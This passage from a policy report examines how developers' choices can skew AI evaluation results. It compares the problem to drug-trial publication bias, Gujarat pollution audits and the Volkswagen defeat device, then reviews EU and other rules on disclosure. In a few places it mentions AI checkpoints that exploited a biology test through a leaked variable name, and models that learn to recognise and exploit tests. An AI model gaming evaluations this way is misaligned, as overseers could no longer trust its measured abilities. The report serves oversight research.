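The unreliable measurement made METR depend more on OpenAI. METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review was meant to protect confidential material and didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.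 OpenAI could have been selective both in the scores it shared and in the conclusions it let METR publish, but there is no evidence that it was.

### The harness and the headline

The settings of a test can matter as much as its scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The harness, the software that connects the model to the games, determines what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long.

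ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Each is the best of six results at different levels of reasoning effort. The Standard score comes from the maximum level, while the Provider Adapter score comes from a lower one; at the maximum level, the Provider Adapter score is 98.6%. By choosing the effort level, a developer could report a Standard score as low as 17.5% or as high as 62.7%. The choice hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, where scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%.

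OpenAI had campaigned for settings like these after a poor result. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff describe being puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. They looked at the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

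A tested party that argues for new settings because it dislikes a score is selecting results, or at least trying to. But OpenAI had a good technical reason for the new settings. It uses the same ones in ChatGPT, so the higher score is probably a better guide to what customers get. ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels.

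Both scores were public, but people repeated the higher one more widely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's score. A regulator could correct the mistake quickly because ARC Prize had published the full table.

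If ARC-AGI-3 tested a dangerous ability, a developer would have the opposite incentive. It could choose the Standard harness and truthfully say that it had used the official one. Developers already vary their scoring rules from one risk to the next. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a report in which one developer gave the model credit on hacking challenges if any of 12 attempts succeeded, but often allowed only one attempt on tests of whether the model could help improve AI. For multiple-choice biology questions, the developer used the consensus of 32 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10% with one try and 72% with 12. The developer disclosed the rules, and there may be good reasons for each, so the difference is only a reason to ask questions.

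The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that one attempt is too few for tests of AI research ability, because a real user can often try several times and keep the best output. It also describes hacking tests on which Meta's model did badly. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. The essay argues that Meta's tests could not have ruled out that the model was dangerous, but doesn't claim that it was. Meta may have tested badly rather than reported selectively. Showing selection would require evidence that Meta had run the stronger version and left it out.

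### What model reports leave out

Reed and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of what developers report about biological and chemical tests. They compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed. STREAM has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives to each other, covering details such as the grading method, the model version and the performance of human experts. For most tests, two researchers judged each criterion separately, then all three authors settled any disagreements. The team then invited the companies to object.

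Their summary counts 23 criteria, and at least one report met 16 of them in part or in full. No single report met nearly that many on any one test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a test of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 5 of 19. For the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Since each developer included something that another left out, secrecy can't explain all of the gaps.

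None of the three reports included example questions or specified which results would have changed its conclusion. The second omission matters more for selection, because a developer that hasn't defined a dangerous result beforehand can decide what counts as one after seeing the scores. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the scores would combine into a higher or lower risk rating.

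These findings show poor reporting, but not that any developer suppressed a result. The reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies couldn't have followed it. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were already among the most open, so their sample probably makes the industry look better than it was. They thought reporting was improving.

More recent comparisons cover more companies in less detail. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. One of the graded areas was risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in it, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index criticises xAI for having no data on whether its models can do AI research.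 Grades like these can't show whether a developer didn't run a test or ran it and didn't report it.

A missing score can also have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Several leading models score above 90 on it, so it no longer separates them. The paper adds that developers may drop a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. Comparing a new system card with an old one doesn't reveal why a score is missing. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its graders, datasets and other details change.

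*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for statistical signs of selection by sorting benchmarks into those that developers seemed to optimise for and those they didn't, then estimating models' general ability from each set. If developers were training for particular benchmarks or reporting only their good scores, models should look more capable on the first set. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine benchmarks in one set and ten in the other, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The result is still evidence against the idea that selection badly distorts public capability scores across the industry, though it provides little evidence about tests of dangerous abilities.

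### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that its abilities were limited. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

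METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on much unpublished material. Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, along with a version of another report with five redacted passages restored.

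The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR considered this a significant problem, since knowing only that the chance is below 50% is not enough to conclude that the risk is very low. It also noted that the table containing the question was labelled as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.

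Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be right, but following up only the worrying answers can only reduce their number, even if some of the other 11 employees had also misread the question. METR called this a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, and nothing in them suggested that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

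Anthropic then wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In the summary of its original review, METR says that Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. Anthropic had already disclosed the five initial answers in the Opus 4.6 system card, and it told METR about the missing response itself, so the error looks more like carelessness than concealment. The selective follow-up is closer to real selection, because Anthropic knew which answers it was asking people to reconsider.

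METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but didn't think the report had shown this. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a risky field of research. A regulator with only the Risk Report would have had neither kind of evidence. A regulator can also ask for a benchmark to be rerun, but a survey is harder to check because employees who have already discussed their answers with their employer can't take it afresh.

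Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, though the review was published without redactions. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, which weakened the veto because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, didn't need the developers' approval.

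## Drug trials, pollution audits and vehicle tests

Usually only an AI developer knows which evaluation results it left out. But in medicine, a regulator often has a list of trials and their results, so researchers can compare the trials companies ran with those published in journals.

### Antidepressants, with and without the missing trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. Before the results are in, the plan for each trial must name the primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded. The company later submits the results and the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. Medical journals, by contrast, receive only what companies and researchers choose to send them.

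*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with journal articles on the same trials. The files covered 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a journal article on each trial and, if they found none, wrote to the manufacturer.

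| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have counted 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%.

The articles also made the drugs look stronger. The average effect size, meaning a drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

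Missing trials explain only part of this gap. The average effect was 0.37 in the FDA's figures for the trials that reached a journal. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap came from leaving trials out, and the other 0.04 from how authors reported the trials they published. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the primary outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one. A list of trials without their results would have revealed the 23 missing trials, but not the omitted or downplayed results in these 11 articles.

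Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so selection exaggerated a real benefit. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so some of the results they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in those articles.

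*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* added 31 trials of newer drugs, for a total of 105. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable. Journals published only 25 of those 52. Of the 25, 10 were reported as positive and another 5 had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked. A hurried reader would have recognised only the remaining 10 as failures.

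Reporting has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 paper, under the same title, with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Journals also accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 4 of 37 (11%) in the older group, by the update's count. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. With only four drugs, one company's reporting practices can change these figures a lot.

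Vilazodone, one of the four, shows how hard it can be to decide which results count. The FDA had seven trials of the drug, two positive and five negative, and approved it. Journals published only the two positive trials. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. But when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap almost disappeared, because none of the five negative trials had used such a dose.

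The manufacturer could therefore have called the failed trials exploratory, as an AI developer might call its weaker runs. But Turner and colleagues point out that the FDA approves doses according to which ones succeeded. Counting only the approved doses would again select for good results.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The US government launched a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading journals soon made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 law required it for many trials. A registered trial has to name its primary outcome, so readers can see whether the researchers later switched to one with more favorable results.

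In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

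They also found a plausible mechanism. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome, so almost half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome at the end.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that registration may not have caused the drop. All the trials after the dividing line were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. They could rule out some explanations, because the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after) and companies supported nearly all the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had become more involved in running trials, which could also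 have contributed.

The dates in their tables further weaken the causal explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened, so they registered after starting but before publishing. Registration may have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes late, but it can't have affected the original designs.

A rough sorting of the tables suggests that harder targets aren't the main reason fewer later trials found a benefit. Many early trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or artery width, while most later ones counted deaths and illnesses, which may be harder to reduce. Among trials that counted deaths or illnesses, about 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

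Null results are common in very large trials anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33. Registration probably contributed to the drop in positive results among heart trials, but by an unknown amount. The antidepressant studies are better evidence about selection because they compare two records of the same trials.

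### Who obeys the registration rules

US law requires the trials it covers to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report summary results within 12 months of their main completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. Compliance is inconsistent. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites an earlier finding that 29.5% of trials had disclosed no results four years after completion. It also cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid reporting results.

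*Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* says that a 2016 rule gave the FDA the power to fine those who break reporting rules, but it still describes under-reporting as a problem. In 2022, Turner and colleagues wrote that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines but hadn't, which they blamed on a lack of political will. They also wrote that many journals with a registration policy still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

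ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of them fall outside the law's reporting requirements. For those studies, failing to report results may not break any US rule.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The factory picks and pays the auditor. The average bill was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

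Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to need an audit and randomly put about half under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the rechecks.

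The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers secretly rechecked a sample of those plants too. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the researchers found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the researchers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

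The new rules cut false compliance readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme.

Actual pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

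The regulator's penalties help explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to punish it severely.

The experiment can't show whether random assignment of auditors alone produced these results, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depend on one another. Even with rechecks, an auditor who needs the plant to rehire him gains from leniency. An assigned auditor may skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them, and one with a generous fee but no rechecks can skip them too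 and keep the money.

Two findings hint that the accuracy bonuses and rechecks helped, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Auditors who had recently faced a recheck also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. The experiment provides no separate estimate of the effect of assigning auditors instead of letting plants choose them.

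The study has other limits. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year. The sample of rechecks under the old rules was partly chosen to cover particular auditors. Two years may be too short to see whether auditors and recheckers would start to collude.

### Cars that recognise the test

In a standard emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The manufacturer usually selects and prepares the vehicle, and often runs the test itself. Even an honest manufacturer will choose a car in good condition and take advantage of whatever the rules allow. The test therefore measures the emissions of a well-prepared car on a schedule the manufacturer knew in advance.

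Regulators check these results in several ways. In a confirmatory test, officials repeat the procedure in their own laboratory, on models they pick at random or because something looks wrong. This can expose false or careless results, but the manufacturer's preparation still affects the outcome, because officials normally follow the same schedule and may be using a vehicle the manufacturer supplied. Regulators can keep the manufacturer from choosing the vehicle by borrowing cars from their owners, and can avoid the known schedule by testing on the road with portable equipment attached to the exhaust. Road results are noisier because traffic, weather and hills vary between trips.

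In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in millions of diesel cars to detect laboratory tests. The software detected a test from signs such as the pattern of speeds and a steering wheel that didn't turn. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where some models emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

The laboratory scores were authentic. A second test on the same driving schedule would have produced the same low figures, even on a car officials had chosen themselves. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads, and US regulators then pressed the company for an explanation.

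A single fraud doesn't show how common such frauds are. But a fixed test can mislead even without fraud, because engineers have good reason to make a car perform best under test conditions. Other manufacturers' diesels also tended to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory.

### Which findings carry over to AI

The antidepressant findings are a warning about published AI results. Nobody could have calculated the 32% inflation from the journals alone. For most AI runs, no regulator holds records comparable to the FDA's, so outsiders cannot estimate any similar inflation.

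The 32% figure doesn't apply to AI evaluations. The FDA's files held about six trials per antidepressant, each with dozens or hundreds of patients, while an AI developer may be able to run a test six times in a day. That gives the developer far more results to choose from, although repeated runs on one checkpoint probably vary less than trials on different patients.

The switched outcomes are just as relevant to AI evaluations. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Even with a list of runs, a developer could still choose its scoring rule afterwards unless it had named the rule in advance, as pre-registration of AI evaluations would require.

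Outside AI evaluators have some of the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors, since they often depend on the developer for access and sometimes for permission to publish. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that such incentives can change what the same people report. But the auditors apparently made up much of what they falsely reported, and there is no sign that AI evaluators do this, so an 80% improvement would be a poor forecast for AI evaluation. Random assignment would also be more limited, because far fewer organisations could test a frontier model than could sample a chimney's emissions.

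Paying auditors for accuracy depends on agreed ways of measuring. Gujarat's auditors and recheckers used the same technology and procedures, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. But two honest AI evaluators can get different scores because one is better at eliciting a model's capabilities. If the bonus depended on matching the recheck, the better evaluator could lose it.

AI evaluations can be easier to repeat than pollution audits, because a developer can keep a checkpoint and let someone else test the identical model. The recheckers in Gujarat had to assume that a factory was running much as it had ten days earlier. AI loses this advantage if the developer deletes the checkpoint, and the advantage shrinks if the released product has different tools, filters or instructions. An approved drug stays the same for decades, so a complete file on it remains useful, whereas the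 file on an AI model may describe a product that the developer has already replaced.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to exploit a test without anyone intending it, as some of OpenAI's checkpoints did on a biology test. Changing the test makes it harder to exploit. Car regulators could also measure the same gases on the road, but a real-world check would be too dangerous for the most serious AI risks.

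## Who chooses under current AI laws and agreements

AI laws in late 2026 mostly let developers choose their own tests and hire their own outside evaluators. They differ more in what developers must hand over afterwards and whether officials can ask for the rest. The European Union has the strongest powers, under its AI Act and a code of practice that developers may sign. California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York and Illinois have similar laws. The US and UK governments test models by agreement with developers, while China has a standard for how providers should do their own testing.

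| Regime | Who picks the tests? | Who picks the evaluator? | What must the developer disclose? | Can the authority demand more? | Must the developer show bad results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 | The AI Office, for its own evaluations | The Commission | Whatever the request specifies | Yes | Yes, if the request covers them |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer, for four required risks | The developer | All relevant results | Yes | Yes, if relevant |
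| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Not routinely | In summary |
| US and UK government testers (voluntary) | The government body, within the access it gets | The government body does the testing | What the developer agrees to share | No | No legal duty |
| China's generative AI standard | The provider, which then samples its questions at random | The provider, which may test itself | An assessment report | Yes | Yes, as pass rates |

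### The EU's powers to ask and to test

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

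Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the records the Act requires developers to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must specify the information and the deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer is still responsible for anything its lawyers leave out when they reply on its behalf.

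The word "incomplete" matters most for selection. If the Commission asks for every run of a hacking test on every checkpoint and a developer sends only three of the thirty runs, it risks a fine even if all three are genuine. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power has limits. The Commission can't easily ask for results from a test it has never heard of. It can request only what it needs to assess compliance, and a developer might argue that hundreds of exploratory runs fall outside that. The threat of a fine also works only if the Commission has some chance of finding the missing runs. Two other tools may help it find them. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story, reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's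 staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for industry whistleblowers.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluations. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. The developer then picks neither the test nor the evaluator, and it faces a fine if it refuses access.

The office can use this power only after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, and only on one of two grounds. The first is to check compliance when the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient, so the office has to start with the developer's account. The second is to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The second ground doesn't require the office to request documents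 first, which makes it more useful against a developer whose paperwork looks complete.

Article 93 covers corrective measures. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade report that relays the news site Heise. The Commission would presumably need more than suspicion about a missing evaluation score to justify a recall.

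### What the Code of Practice leaves to developers

Many of the largest developers rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Martino Lena describes the Code as creating a presumption of compliance, but under the Code's own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still object to what a signatory does.

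The Code limits a developer's choice of which risks to test. Every signatory has to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; of humans losing control of a model; of large-scale cyberattacks; and of harmful manipulation. It also has to look for further risks. But because the first item groups four kinds of weapon together, the Code doesn't explicitly require a chemistry test. This could matter, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists no chemistry tests.

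Signatories still choose the tests, but the Code requires these tests to be at least "state of the art" and to include some open-ended testing. Elicitation must also match what a likely attacker could manage, so signatories can't rely on a reassuring score from a weak attempt. Beyond these requirements, the Code lets signatories choose their methods and gives examples, from question sets to studies of how much a model helps real people.

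Signatories also define their own danger levels in a document called a safety framework. The levels have to be measurable, and a developer has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model. By then, the developer may have months of evaluation results, so it could adjust a level after seeing the scores. But it would have to record the change and the reason in a changelog that the AI Office can read.

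The most important rule about selection requires a signatory's report to the AI Office on each new model to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The report must also explain how the developer elicited and scored the model, and compare scores across versions and settings. A developer that tested a dangerous ability with two harnesses and got very different scores should therefore report both. No other regime in the table has a comparable rule.

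Martino Lena objects that the Code lets developers decide what counts as relevant. A developer might sincerely regard a run with an odd prompt as irrelevant, and the AI Office would have no reason to ask about it. She proposes that the office publish a list of the judgment calls developers make over a model's lifecycle, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each developer would then state what it decided in each case and why. The office could compare the answers to see which developers were outliers, without telling any of them how to decide.

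Martino Lena also says that developers don't have to disclose these judgment calls as decisions, which is slightly too strong for signatories. They have to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and show the AI Office this information on request. But they don't have to keep it in one place and can compile it after the office asks. A record that a developer assembles afterwards is weaker evidence than one it wrote when it made the decisions. Her list would also let the office see the choices without asking.

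Signatories must keep a detailed description of the evaluations they run under the Code, with results, for at least ten years after release. This record is fairly close to a register of runs, but it covers only evaluations conducted "pursuant to" the Code. It is unclear whether these include the many informal tests researchers run while building a model.

### Unredacted reports, sometimes three weeks late

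Signatories send the AI Office model reports with no redactions except those that national security laws require. Trade secrets and hazardous details can therefore justify withholding a result from the public but not from the office. Signatories publish a shorter version only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Developers normally have to send the report by the time they release the model. But if the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. The interim report has to justify the release and describe any major changes in the risks, but the Code doesn't require it to include the section with the evaluation results. A model can therefore be on sale for three weeks before the office sees those results.

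Signatories have to run lighter tests throughout development, at points they choose, but the full assessment and the report are due only when a model is about to go on the market. A developer that uses a powerful model internally for months may not have to report on it to the AI Office during that time. The Code asks for a description of how the developer has used the model, but the developer submits this with the report.

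### Five random samples from each test

Signatories must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any other examples that materially affect how the risk looks. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

These samples help readers spot a test that measures the wrong thing. If a model had guessed answers from a leaked variable name, as some of OpenAI's checkpoints did, an official might notice it in the transcripts. But five samples can easily miss a problem. If a problem occurs in 10% of a model's attempts, five random samples have a 41% chance of including it. If it occurs in 1%, the chance is about 5%, and the office would need about 300 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

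The samples also come from evaluations the developer has decided to report. Randomly sampling answers from a test can't reveal that the developer left out another test, or another run of the same one. And the developer draws the sample itself, so the AI Office has to trust that it was random.

### Who appoints the outside evaluators

An early draft of the Code would have given the AI Office a larger role. The Decoder quoted it as requiring independent expert testing before release "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". Appendix 3.5 of the final text requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model, and the signatories appoint these evaluators.

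The appendix requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must explain its choice to the AI Office with reference to these qualifications, and pass on the evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements allow. Having to explain the choice makes it harder to hire an obviously unqualified firm. But if several firms are qualified, the developer can still choose the one it expects to be most lenient, and its explanation would look the same as for any of the others.

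The Code does more to set the conditions under which evaluators work. They should get enough computing power to repeat runs, past evaluation results where appropriate, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office could ask about this gap, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI, a signatory, broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to comply.

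Two exceptions let a developer go without outside evaluators. One applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't find qualified evaluators. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Such a model must raise no materially different danger and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't add materially to the risk. The developer chooses the benchmarks, so its selection could free the model from outside testing altogether. The other two conditions and a required margin for error make this harder to abuse.

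After release, signatories have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers choose these evaluators too, but they use published criteria. If an evaluator follows the rules for reporting vulnerabilities, the developer normally can't delay publication of its findings by more than 30 business days. This limit might not have helped METR with its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which drew on confidential information, but it gives researchers who test a released model a way to publish without the developer's approval.

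### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August 2026, less than a month after it got them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests to companies under Article 91. The first covered model safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, and the second covered copyright and the content companies had used for training.

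It is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies but gives no number for the safety requests. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. One of the two outlets probably applied the number to the wrong set of requests. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, and Arab48 notes that receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

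The questions about external evaluations could give the Commission its first systematic picture of how developers choose and equip their testers. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the Commission asked for complete lists of runs or only for descriptions of company policy.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has run its own evaluation under Article 92. In September, etailment reported that the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about it. The office was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to KIRO 7. But it has to watch a whole industry, so it will probably depend on developers' own tests for some time, even where the law lets it run others.

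Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that the existing powers are enough, though some member states want more. According to Arab48, she told reporters that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts and advises companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to take.

### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

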